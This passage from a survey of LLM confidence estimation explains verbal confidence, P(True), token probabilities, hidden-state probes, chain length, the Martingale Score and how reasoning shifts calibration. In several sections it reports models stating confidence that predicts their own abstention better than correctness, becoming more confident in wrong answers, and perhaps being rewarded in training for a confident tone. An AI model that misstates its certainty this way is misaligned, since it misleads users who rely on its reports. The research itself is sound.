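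Verbal confidence is the easiest signal to obtain because it works with any model that returns text and needs only one short extra reply. After the model answers, the tester sends a second message asking how likely the answer is to be correct, and a program extracts the number from the reply. Matta and colleagues ask for only a probability, at temperature 0, and discard any reply without a usable number between 0 and 1. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) uses two other formats, an integer from 0 to 100 and a choice among ten labelled classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which count as 0.05 to 0.95.

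The tester can also ask a yes-or-no question and look at the probabilities behind the reply. In Matta and colleagues' version, the model sees its own answer and has to say whether it is correct, in a single word, True or False. The tester ignores which word comes out and records the probability the model gave to each word as its first token:

confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If True has a probability of 0.72 and False 0.18, the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. This signal, usually written P(True), requires an interface that reports token probabilities. It can't be computed when the interface lists neither word.

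P(True) comes from Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues had models state a probability along with the answer, and found these stated probabilities better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Other researchers reached different conclusions. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), one 2024 study found token probabilities better for less common questions, and another found agreement among samples better than verbal confidence. The method of comparison may explain some of this disagreement. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that changing this method can change which signal looks better, even when the answers stay the same.

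### Reading the token probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token, such as "B", and its probability can serve as the confidence. This probability is often far too high, so Kumaran corrects it with temperature scaling. After the model has answered, this method divides the options' log-probabilities by a temperature T, as in sampling, and converts the results back into probabilities that sum to 1. Kumaran picks the T that gives the lowest ECE on a separate set of questions.

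Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to its chosen option and 0.01 to each of three others. Scaling with a temperature of T = 4.1, the value Kumaran fitted for GPT-4o on one benchmark, lowers the 0.97 to about 0.50. Across two benchmarks, the fitted values ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, so all four models needed a large correction.

Multiplying token probabilities penalises long free-text answers, so testers often take the geometric mean instead. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 have a product of 0.41 and a geometric mean of 0.74. Both measure how predictable the wording was, so "One hundred and twenty pounds" and "£120" will usually get different scores even though they mean the same thing.

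Token probabilities can also refine a stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version in which the model is about to write the first digit after "0." and the tester reads the probability P(d) of each digit d:

confidence = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If a model gives the first digit after the decimal point a probability of 0.6 of being 9, 0.3 of being 8 and 0.1 of being 5, its confidence, taken as the weighted average, is 0.83. A model that always writes "0.9" may still give different probabilities to the other digits on different questions, so this method can separate some answers that would otherwise have the same confidence.

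DeepConf, which Fu and colleagues introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), covers the chain as well as the answer. For each token, it averages the log-probabilities of the k most likely candidates and reverses the sign:

C = −(1/k) × Σ log P(j)

The formula gives higher values when one candidate dominates, because the others then have very negative log-probabilities. With k = 4, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.46, while four candidates at 0.25 give 1.39. The value is not a probability of being right, and a wrong formula in the model's output scores high if each of its tokens was easy to predict.

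How uncertainty changes along the chain may also be informative. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) summarises token-level uncertainty by features such as its slope. Across five models on a maths and a logic benchmark, these features predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of up to 0.807, and the first few hundred tokens were enough to reach 0.801.

Two problems limit these methods with reasoning models. First, *SELFDOUBT* points out that the companies that sell such models often don't report token probabilities. Second, the chain largely determines the answer token. If a chain ends by repeating its calculation that a coat cost £120, the answer "£120" will have a probability near 1 whether or not the calculation was sound. The probability then mostly measures whether the answer matches the chain.

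Kumaran tried to avoid this by cutting off the last 5% of each chain and asking the model for its current answer. On one set of very hard questions, the cut came too early, and the AUROC was about 0.52. Reading the probabilities after the full chain raised it only to 0.58.

Higher probability at the answer token might be a bad sign, but the evidence for this is indirect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off, and fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict correctness. The weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. Althoubi interprets this as a reversal in what the signal means, though in the 32B model the weight was negative in both modes. A weight in a joint formula can also turn negative because the other signals carry the same information,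 so a negative weight doesn't show that the log-probability would mislead someone who used it alone.

### Training a probe on hidden states

While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state h and returns a probability that the answer is correct. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard linear form:

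p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The tester collects answers already marked right or wrong, records the hidden state at a fixed position in each, such as the last token, and fits w and b.

Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply the idea to single steps. They built a training set of 8,000 labelled steps by taking correct solutions to school maths problems and having GPT-4o write a faulty version of a step. Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Chen and colleagues fitted one probe per head, kept the heads whose probes worked best, and trained a final classifier on their combined output.

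Some individual heads identified correct steps with up to 85% accuracy. That figure is somewhat inflated because Chen and colleagues used the same validation set to choose the best heads and to measure their accuracy. The test also used faulty steps generated on purpose by another model, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares reasoning models' verbal confidence with a probe at the point where the chain ends and the answer begins. The probe did better in all 24 comparisons of ECE, AUROC and Brier score, across two model families and four sets of factual questions. Its ECE was 5 to 38 times lower and stayed low on benchmarks outside the training data. But the probe was poor at choosing between candidate answers, possibly because it had learned to detect hard questions, which helps rank answers to different questions but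 can't separate two answers to the same one.

### Measuring the length of the chain

Reasoning models tend to write more when they end up wrong. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong chain was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, although the two length distributions overlapped heavily. A tester can convert a chain's token count into a probability by using answers already marked right or wrong. If 90% of the marked answers with chains under 1,000 tokens are correct, new answers with chains that short get a confidence of 0.9.

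In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues found chain length about as useful as verbal confidence, and complementary to it. They report that longer chains are still linked to wrong answers after adjusting for question difficulty, which can produce both. They trace part of this link to "forking" tokens, points in the chain where the model's next-token probabilities are spread over several continuations.

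They also argue that training a model to reason is what makes length informative. Althoubi reports that their AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and from 0.56 to 0.60 for the base models. Althoubi's own results on open-ended competition maths don't fit that explanation. Across eight models, the average AUROC was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without, and the highest value came from a model with no reasoning training.

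Althoubi suggests that both sets of results are right and that the type of question explains the difference. The AUROC for length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, which resemble the ones Devic and colleagues used. Length can separate correct from incorrect answers only if it varies enough between answers.

Some signals that appear to measure doubt may actually measure answer length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers to maths problems gave an AUROC of 0.807. When Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance.

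On some tasks, longer chains may even go with better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) scored models on finding causal links in documents, penalising both missed and invented links. Most models did slightly better with longer chains. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.50 on its shortest quarter of chains and 0.58 on its longest. The correlations between length and score were below 0.2, so length was a weak signal.

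### What verbal confidence tracks

Many deployed models provide little indication of confidence beyond the number they state in words, so it is important to know what that number depends on. Kumaran tested whether it tracks how likely the answer is to be correct or how likely the model is to keep it.

Each model first answered a question and then, in a separate call, rated its confidence. Neither prompt mentioned what would come next. In a third call, the model received the question and its answer again and had to choose between giving the answer to a fictitious user and abstaining. The standard prompt included an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions had no correct option. A neutral version left out both.

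Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without writing a chain of thought. One set had four-option factual questions adapted from SimpleQA, and the other had ten-option science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. This gave eight model-benchmark pairs.

Kumaran computed two AUROCs for each signal on the same answers. The correctness AUROC measured how well the signal separated correct answers from wrong ones, and the abstention AUROC measured how well it separated answers the model later gave from those it withheld. The gap is the abstention AUROC minus the correctness AUROC. On SimpleQA, Qwen's 0–100 rating had an AUROC of 0.63 for correctness and 0.88 for abstention, a gap of 0.25. Qwen's calibrated token probability had 0.73 for correctness and 0.67 for abstention.

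| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Median gap | Pairings with a gap above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal, ten classes | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 | 7 of 8 |
| Verbal, 0–100 | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 | 6 of 7 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.018 | 2 of 8 |

(The second row leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, which rated more than 98% of its answers at 100.) The pattern held under the neutral prompt, even though GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%.

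Kumaran then tested four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in thinking mode) on the same two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and the hard part of SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. The gap for verbal confidence was positive in 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairings, with a median of +0.16. Token probabilities no longer predicted correctness better than verbal confidence, which beat them in four of the seven pairings where both were available, as one would expect if the reasoning chain has already determined the answer token.

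### Could it be a noisy estimate of correctness?

A gap of this kind can appear even when verbal confidence is a calibrated probability of correctness, so it doesn't show that the confidence tracks something else. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states a confidence of 0.9 on half its answers and 0.6 on the other half, and later withholds every answer below 0.7. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because some answers at 0.9 are wrong and most at 0.6 are right. The gap of 0.30 is larger than any in Kumaran's study.

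Kumaran recognises this and runs a further test, using token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness. For each pairing, Kumaran fits a straight line that predicts verbal confidence from token probability, then subtracts the prediction from the verbal confidence. If verbal confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran argues, the remainder would be noise and would predict nothing. The remainder of the ten-class rating predicted abstention in all eight pairings, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When the subtraction was reversed, the remainder of token probability had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention.

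The argument works only if the noise affects the stated confidence but not the later decision. Suppose two answers each have a 0.7 chance of being right, but noise makes the model's internal estimates 0.8 and 0.6. If both the rating and the decision depend on that estimate, the model rates the first answer 0.8 and gives it, and rates the second 0.6 and withholds it. Subtracting 0.7 from each rating leaves +0.1 and −0.1. These remainders predict the decision but are unrelated to correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found.

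In Kumaran's preferred account, verbal confidence combines evidence about correctness with a separate commitment component that averages zero and is unrelated to correctness. But an error shared by the rating and the decision would have the same properties, and the subtraction can't distinguish the two. Verbal confidence could therefore still be a noisy estimate that the model simply compares with a threshold to make its decision. The subtraction does count against the more hopeful idea that verbal confidence contains a lot of evidence about correctness that token probabilities miss, at least in models that answer without a chain of thought.

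Kumaran also probed Gemma 4's internal activations on SimpleQA. At the token right after the answer, before the model had seen any prompt about abstaining, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared after the model had generated its answer. Gemma 3 gave similar results.

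The weight vectors of the two probes were almost at right angles, which Kumaran takes as a sign that commitment and correctness are separate inside the model. But on this benchmark, Gemma 4 withheld 14.1% of its correct answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones. Its decisions to withhold were so weakly related to correctness that the two vectors could hardly have aligned.

In a final experiment, Kumaran altered Gemma 4's hidden state while the model was deciding whether to answer. The state was shifted along the difference between answers with high and low verbal confidence, after removing the part of that difference shared with token probability. Shifting it towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while shifting it towards high confidence had a smaller effect. This is good evidence that the confidence rating and the decision to abstain have a common internal cause, though that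 cause could be an imperfect estimate of correctness.

On both accounts, someone deciding whether to trust an answer can treat a high rating as a fairly good sign that the model will keep giving that answer, and a weaker sign that the answer is right.

### Whether the wording matches the internal estimates

People also infer confidence from the way a chain is written. "This must be £120" sounds surer than "it might be £120". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, examined whether such wording agrees with estimates computed from the model itself. A separate language model scored the decisiveness D of each step from 0 to 1, after a check against human ratings. Gani and colleagues then compared D with an internal confidence C:

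F = 1 − |D − C|

If a step has a decisiveness of 0.95 and an internal confidence of 0.7, F is 0.75. F is 1 when the two match, whether they are both high or both low.

They computed C in three ways:

- The first, called RCC, combines the token probabilities in a step, using hidden states to judge how the step relates to the previous one, and then blends the result with the confidence of earlier steps.
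- The second is DeepConf, divided by 8 and capped at 1 to fit the scale.
- The third cuts the chain off just before a step, generates ten continuations, and takes the share that a judge finds consistent with the original step.

The seven models were DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, an 8B model distilled from an R1 model's reasoning chains, and two versions each of two small instruction-tuned models, one with extra training on reasoning chains and one without. The five datasets were AIME (competition maths), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), LegalBench (law), MuSR (multi-step stories) and Humanity's Last Exam.

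The 8B DeepSeek model got 6.3% of the questions right on Humanity's Last Exam and 76.2% on LegalBench, but its mean decisiveness was nearly the same on both, at 0.68 and 0.67. Decisiveness applies to single steps and accuracy to final answers, so a chain can contain many sound, firmly worded steps and still end in a mistake. Even so, a reader could not have told from the chains' overall tone which dataset the model did badly on.

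The internal estimates didn't reflect the difference in accuracy either. They averaged between 0.65 and 0.73 on Humanity's Last Exam and between 0.67 and 0.75 on LegalBench. Wording can therefore match an internal estimate reasonably well even when neither is any use as a guide to accuracy.

The confidence estimates also differed for the same chains. For QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, average confidence was 0.82 under RCC, 0.70 under resampling and 0.61 under DeepConf, while the decisiveness of the wording was 0.55. The wording was much too cautious by RCC's estimate but about right by DeepConf's. The choice of estimate also changed which model counted as more faithful, since the 8B DeepSeek model scored higher than QwQ-32B under RCC and DeepConf but lower under resampling.

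Some of the differences in level come from arbitrary scaling. For example, dividing DeepConf by 4 instead of 8 would double every value below the cap. The rankings also differed, and they don't depend on the divisor. Across whole chains, the rank correlation with decisiveness was 0.631 for DeepConf and 0.104 for resampling. DeepConf's correlation may be higher because it is computed from the probabilities of the same words that decisiveness describes. None of the three measures can be taken as the model's true confidence.

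Training on reasoning chains changed models' wording more than their internal confidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered decisiveness on SuperGPQA from 0.80 to 0.46, while RCC rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The chains contained more self-questioning, without a matching drop in internal confidence. Prompting for faithful expressions of confidence raised accuracy but left faithfulness almost unchanged.

### Access, cost and known failures

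| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | Text | One short reply | Often near certainty; predicts abstention better than correctness |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One extra token | No value if neither word is among the listed tokens |
| Token log-probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | Depends on wording; close to 1 after a long chain |
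| Probe | Hidden states | Marked answers and training | Poor at choosing between candidate answers |
| Chain length | Token count | None | Strength, and sometimes direction, varies with the task |

Agreement needs only text as well, but it multiplies the cost by the number of samples.

Published AUROCs are a poor basis for choosing between these signals unless they come from the same questions. Multiple-choice tests limit the AUROC of every signal, because a lucky guess can't be distinguished from a wrong one without the answer key. Althoubi calculates this limit for Gemma 3 12B, which got 38.6% of a set of four-option questions right. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, about 53% of its correct answers were luck, and no signal computed from its output could have an AUROC above 0.735. Agreement's AUROC of 0.605 on those questions is therefore less poor than it would be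 if 1.0 were attainable.

Combining signals may not help much. Althoubi fitted a formula combining six signals on one maths benchmark, and it did no better than agreement alone on four other benchmarks. Applying a formula to a different model family mostly preserved the ranking of answers but made calibration worse. A formula fitted on Gemma 3 had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo 3, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo 3. Testers therefore need to fit the conversion from any signal to a probability using the same model's marked answers to the kind of questions it will be asked.

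## How confidence changes as a model reasons

Many models let the user choose how much reasoning to allow before the answer. Some offer a few levels of effort, and others accept a thinking budget, which limits the number of reasoning tokens. More reasoning usually makes answers more accurate, but studies disagree about whether it also makes the model's confidence more accurate.

Studies of how reasoning affects confidence can disagree partly because calibration error depends on accuracy as well as confidence. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right with an average confidence of 0.85, and is overconfident at every confidence level. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25. With more reasoning, it gets 75% right with an average confidence of 0.92 and is still overconfident at every level, so its ECE falls to 0.17. One researcher could correctly report that reasoning improved the model's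 calibration, and another that it made the model more confident.

### Giving a model longer to think

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found both effects. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five sets of questions, and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised the two models' average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered their average ECE by 5.5 points.

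If confidence had stayed the same, the ECE of a model that was overconfident throughout would have fallen by as much as accuracy rose, 10.8 points. Average confidence therefore probably rose by about 5 points, and calibration improved only because accuracy rose faster. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose by more. This may be because thinking for longer can't give a model a fact it never learned, but can give it more reasons for its guess.

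Mei and colleagues then looked at the questions that a model got wrong at all three levels of effort. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. ECE on wrong answers equals the average confidence, so both models became more confident in their wrong answers, which is bad for anyone who reads one. This doesn't establish that confidence became less useful overall, because that also depends on the right answers. If confidence in the right answers rose by 10 points, the wrong answers would be easier to pick out than before.

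The reliability diagrams are better evidence of harm. With more reasoning, a larger share of answers had a confidence between 90% and 95%, and a smaller share of those answers were right. However, the models broke the required answer format more often at high effort, especially on GPQA, so the three effort levels don't cover exactly the same questions.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reaches a more negative conclusion, but it measures how well models reproduce experts' confidence ratings, not how well they estimate the probability that their own answers are right. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) ends many sentences in its reports with a label, such as "medium confidence", that rates the evidence for the statement. Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to choose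 the right one out of four. Accuracy is the share of labels a model guessed correctly, and "overconfidence" means that its labels were higher on average than the experts'.

With no thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a small thinking budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget of 24,576. The peak is only ten statements above the starting point, which could be chance. Overconfidence changed more, rising from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% at 384 tokens. In a second test, on how sure experts are that various substances cause cancer, it rose similarly from 15.6% to 35.6%. A short period of thinking evidently made Gemini judge the evidence to be stronger than the experts did, but it might not have the same effect on Gemini's confidence in its own answers.

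Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 48.7% of the labels correctly by reasoning alone and 89.3% when it could search the web. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than the amount of reasoning. But IPCC reports are public, and each label is printed at the end of its sentence, so the model may have found the answers by searching. Repeating the test with the reports blocked from the search results would show how much of the gain came from reading other evidence.

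### Turning reasoning on

Other studies compare answers given with and without a long chain, and their results depend heavily on the choice of confidence signal. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) had four vision-language models answer four sets of questions about images, once directly and once after an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning raised the ECE of the answer's token probability in 13 of the 16 comparisons, but lowered the ECE of agreement among ten samples in all 16. A third signal, a version of P(True), improved in ten comparisons and got worse in six.

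With reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on a set of hard exam questions rose from 38.1% to 46.0%, but the ECE of its token probability also rose, from 0.485 to 0.525. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average token probability equals accuracy plus ECE, which rose from about 0.87 to 0.98. Almost every answer would then have had a probability close to 1. By the same calculation, average agreement fell from about 0.91 to 0.82, while the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 38.5% to 48.0%.

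Welch and colleagues argue that token probability rises because the chain settles on an answer before the model writes it down. To test this, they took 3,900 chains that mentioned the final answer, replaced every mention with a mask, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The score was 0.498 without a chain and 0.141 with one. Masking the answer brought it back up to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens only brought it to 0.210. Most of the damage therefore came from the chain's stating the answer. (The test was less clean on maths questions, where removing random tokens also did a lot of damage.)

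Agreement avoids this problem because each sample has its own chain. If ten chains reach four different conclusions, the samples disagree even though each final token has a probability near 1. Agreement still fails when all the chains make the same mistake. When the task was to name the breed of a cat or dog in a photograph, reasoning made agreement better calibrated but lowered its ranking score for all four models.

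The stated confidence of models trained to reason often appears better calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, Moore and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.037 for five reasoning models and 0.150 for six chat models on LifeEval, their test about age at death. The prompt asked both groups to write some reasoning first, so the comparison is mainly between kinds of training. Memorised actuarial tables could explain the low errors of three of the reasoning models. The other two, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, rarely showed strong signs of having memorised the tables, but their ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063 were still lower than the best chat model's 0.085. The reasoning models had no such advantage on easy science questions from the SciQ dataset, where both groups had an average ECE between 0.06 and 0.07.

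Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, found a large benefit on problems with several solutions. One example gives ten whole numbers and asks for every subset that adds to 62. There are five such subsets. If a model lists two of them with a confidence of 0.9, it has found 40% of the solutions, so the gap between its confidence and the share it found is 0.5. ECE in this study measures that gap, rather than the usual gap between confidence and how often an answer is right.

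Guan and colleagues compared three pairs of models: Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and on, DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini with o4-mini. On a timetabling task, ECE was above 78% for all three models that wrote short chains. It was at least 18 points lower for their long-chain counterparts, falling below 10% for o4-mini but staying above 56% for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B with thinking on. Only the Qwen pair uses the same model, so differences in training may explain part of the improvement in the other two pairs. The confidence question was also ambiguous because it asked about "the proposed answer". A model that had listed only valid timetables might reasonably have reported high confidence without implying that the list was complete.

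*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) also supports the favourable view, linking better-calibrated verbal confidence to "slow thinking" in the chain of thought.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Comparison | Confidence signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Low and high effort, two models | Verbal | ECE fell 5.5 points on GPQA and rose on SimpleQA |
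| Lacombe and colleagues | 0 and 384 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Guess at experts' confidence | Overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% |
| Welch and colleagues | Without and with a chain, four models | Token probability | ECE rose in 13 of 16 comparisons |
| Welch and colleagues | Without and with a chain, four models | Agreement | ECE fell in 16 of 16 comparisons |
| Michael and colleagues | Six chat and five reasoning models | Verbal | ECE of 0.150 for chat and 0.037 for reasoning models |
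| Guan and colleagues | Three pairs with short and long chains | Verbal, against share of solutions found | ECE lower by at least 18 points |

Much of the conflict disappears when token probability, agreement and verbal confidence are considered separately. Reasoning can inflate token probability and still improve agreement, and Welch and colleagues observed both in the same models. It can also improve verbal confidence while inflating token probability, since a model can write "0.7" after a chain that makes its answer token almost certain.

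The studies of verbal confidence still conflict, probably in part because they use different tasks. When a model looks for timetables, each new one it finds is evidence that its earlier list was incomplete. Guan and colleagues stopped chains of reasoning at various points and found that models stopped later had found more solutions but were less confident. LifeEval asks for a probability that the model can estimate by thinking about how long people live. In both cases, reasoning gives the model information about how uncertain its answer should be. On SimpleQA, however, a model that has misremembered a name may keep reasoning without finding anything that contradicts its mistake.

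It also matters whether reasoning is switched on or only extended. A comparison between a chat model and a reasoning model also reflects other differences in how they were developed. Raising one model's effort level isolates the amount of reasoning, but the model may already solve most of the questions it can at lower effort, so extra tokens add confidence without adding many correct answers. Lacombe and colleagues' result doesn't fully fit this explanation, since overconfidence in their test rose as soon as thinking was switched on. Anyone recalibrating a model's confidence should do so at the effort level they intend to use.

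### Asking for a second look

If a model's own chain of reasoning makes it overconfident, reading the chain critically might help. Mei and colleagues gave the chain and the answer to a fresh copy of the model and asked for a new confidence rating, without letting it change the answer. In one version the prompt was neutral, in a second they asked the model to look for flaws, and in a third they also hid the original confidence.

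On average across Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the neutral prompt slightly raised expected calibration error (ECE). The prompts to look for flaws lowered it, with the largest gains on SimpleQA. Claude was an exception, becoming more confident after reviewing its reasoning chains. The share of its answers with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled.

The improvement in the other two models is hard to interpret. Asking a model to find flaws could lower its confidence in all its answers, which alone would reduce the ECE of an overconfident model. Users need confidence to fall further on wrong answers than on right ones. AUROC measures this difference, unlike ECE.

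### The Martingale Score

All of these comparisons need correct answers, or at least experts' labels. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of reasoning that needs neither. It relies on the principle that a rational reasoner can't predict the direction in which their own belief will change. If someone thinks there is a 0.6 chance of rain tomorrow but expects to say 0.8 after reading the forecast, they already have a reason to say 0.8. They can still expect the forecast to change their mind, as long as the possible changes cancel out. For example, they might think it equally likely to move them to 0.9 or to 0.3, which average 0.6.

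In symbols, if b is the starting belief and Δb is the later belief minus the starting one, then for every value p

E[Δb | b = p] = 0

A sequence of beliefs with this property is called a martingale. To test for it, He and colleagues collect many pairs of starting and later beliefs, and fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief:

Δb = β₁ × b + β₀ + ε

Here ε is whatever the line fails to predict. The Martingale Score M is the fitted slope β₁, which is

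M = Σ (Δb_i − mean of Δb) × (b_i − mean of b) / Σ (b_i − mean of b)²

Suppose a model starts with beliefs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in four statements and ends with 0.1, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.9. The changes are −0.1, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.1, which average zero. The starting beliefs differ from their mean of 0.5 by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. Multiply each change by the matching difference, and the products add up to 0.03 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.03 = 0.07. The squared differences add up to 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20. The score is the first sum divided by the second, 0.07 / 0.20 = 0.35.

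A positive score means the model's reasoning tends to push beliefs further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means beliefs tend to move back towards the middle. Changes can be predictable even when the score is zero. For example, if every belief rose by 0.1, the slope would be zero and the intercept β₀ would be 0.1.

### What the score found

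He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast real events, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided from a paper's abstract and reviews whether a conference should accept it. Each model was tested with no special prompt, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to stick to its initial view. With a chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and prompt had a positive score.

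The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each score is for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over several steps. If ten steps each had a slope of 0.037 around the same central value, a belief would end about 44% further from that value than it began.

The prompts made little difference to the score. The average was 0.082 with the prompt to stick to the initial view and 0.072 with the prompt to think critically, and the confidence intervals overlapped. All three negative scores came from paper review under the prompt to stick to the initial view, where entrenchment should have been strongest. Either the prompts mostly failed to change the models' behaviour or the score doesn't respond well to the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

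In the same study, copies of a model debated each other from opposite sides. On forecasting questions, none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero, and most were negative. In paper review, all 18 were positive, 11 of them significantly, and the highest was 0.25. Debate therefore does not eliminate entrenchment on every task. It may have done better on forecasting because the arguments there offset each other, but debate scores were also less precise, so the study could have missed a small effect.

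### Whether a high score means bad reasoning

On forecasting questions, combinations with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. For models using a chain of thought, the fitted line gives a Brier score slightly below 0.25 when the Martingale Score is zero, and above 0.25 when it is 0.04. A constant confidence of 0.5 scores exactly 0.25, so even combinations without entrenchment were hardly better than guessing.

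That makes the link less impressive. If a forecaster has no skill and events happen half the time, the expected Brier score for a belief b is 0.25 + (b − 0.5)², so anything that moves beliefs away from 0.5 makes the score worse. The harm entrenchment would do to these forecasts therefore follows almost entirely from the formula. Entrenchment might be harmless or even useful when a model's first impressions are good. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the link for paper review, and they attribute this to noise in the acceptance decisions.

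The score also depends on another model, GPT-4o, which read each stage of the reasoning and assigned a belief from 0 to 1. He and colleagues didn't ask the tested models for probabilities. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of two people at 0.72 and 0.88, and with those of three other models at 0.75 to 0.78. He and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that bias in GPT-4o's ratings explains their results.

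Random errors by the judge can't easily explain these slopes. If the judge rates a starting belief too high by chance, the change from there looks too low, which makes the slope more negative. But a systematic error could explain them. Models tend to explore at the start of a chain and write more firmly near the end. If judges take firmer wording as a sign of stronger belief, they will see beliefs become more extreme when only the style has changed. Correlations between judges' ratings can't rule this out, because two judges that exaggerate in the same way will agree. A better check would be to ask the models for a probability at each stage and see whether the slope remains.

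The hardest problem is that the rule concerns what a reasoner itself expects, while the regression uses what happened across a set of questions. The two match only if the starting beliefs are well calibrated. Suppose a model is underconfident at first, giving a probability of 0.4 to statements of which 20% are true and 0.6 to statements of which 80% are true. After some good reasoning, its average beliefs in the two groups are 0.2 and 0.8, which match the fractions that are true. The changes are −0.2 and +0.2, so the Martingale Score is 2, which looks like extreme entrenchment. But if the model gives every statement in a group that group's average, its Brier score has improved from 0.20 to 0.16.

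A model that starts out overconfident can get a negative score. If it assigns probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to events that happen 30% and 70% of the time, and reasoning corrects both, its score is −0.5. He et al. compare the absolute value of the score with accuracy, so this correction would also count as a fault. On forecasting questions, a tester can check the starting beliefs against known outcomes before interpreting the score. Contested opinions allow no such check, so a positive score on them shows only that the judged beliefs moved predictably.

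### Training a model to report its confidence

Some of the overconfidence probably comes from training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Michael and colleagues suggest that when the scores come from human preferences, people may reward a confident tone. Mei and colleagues note that the usual reinforcement learning objectives are not proper scoring rules, so they don't reward a model for stating a probability that matches its chance of being right.

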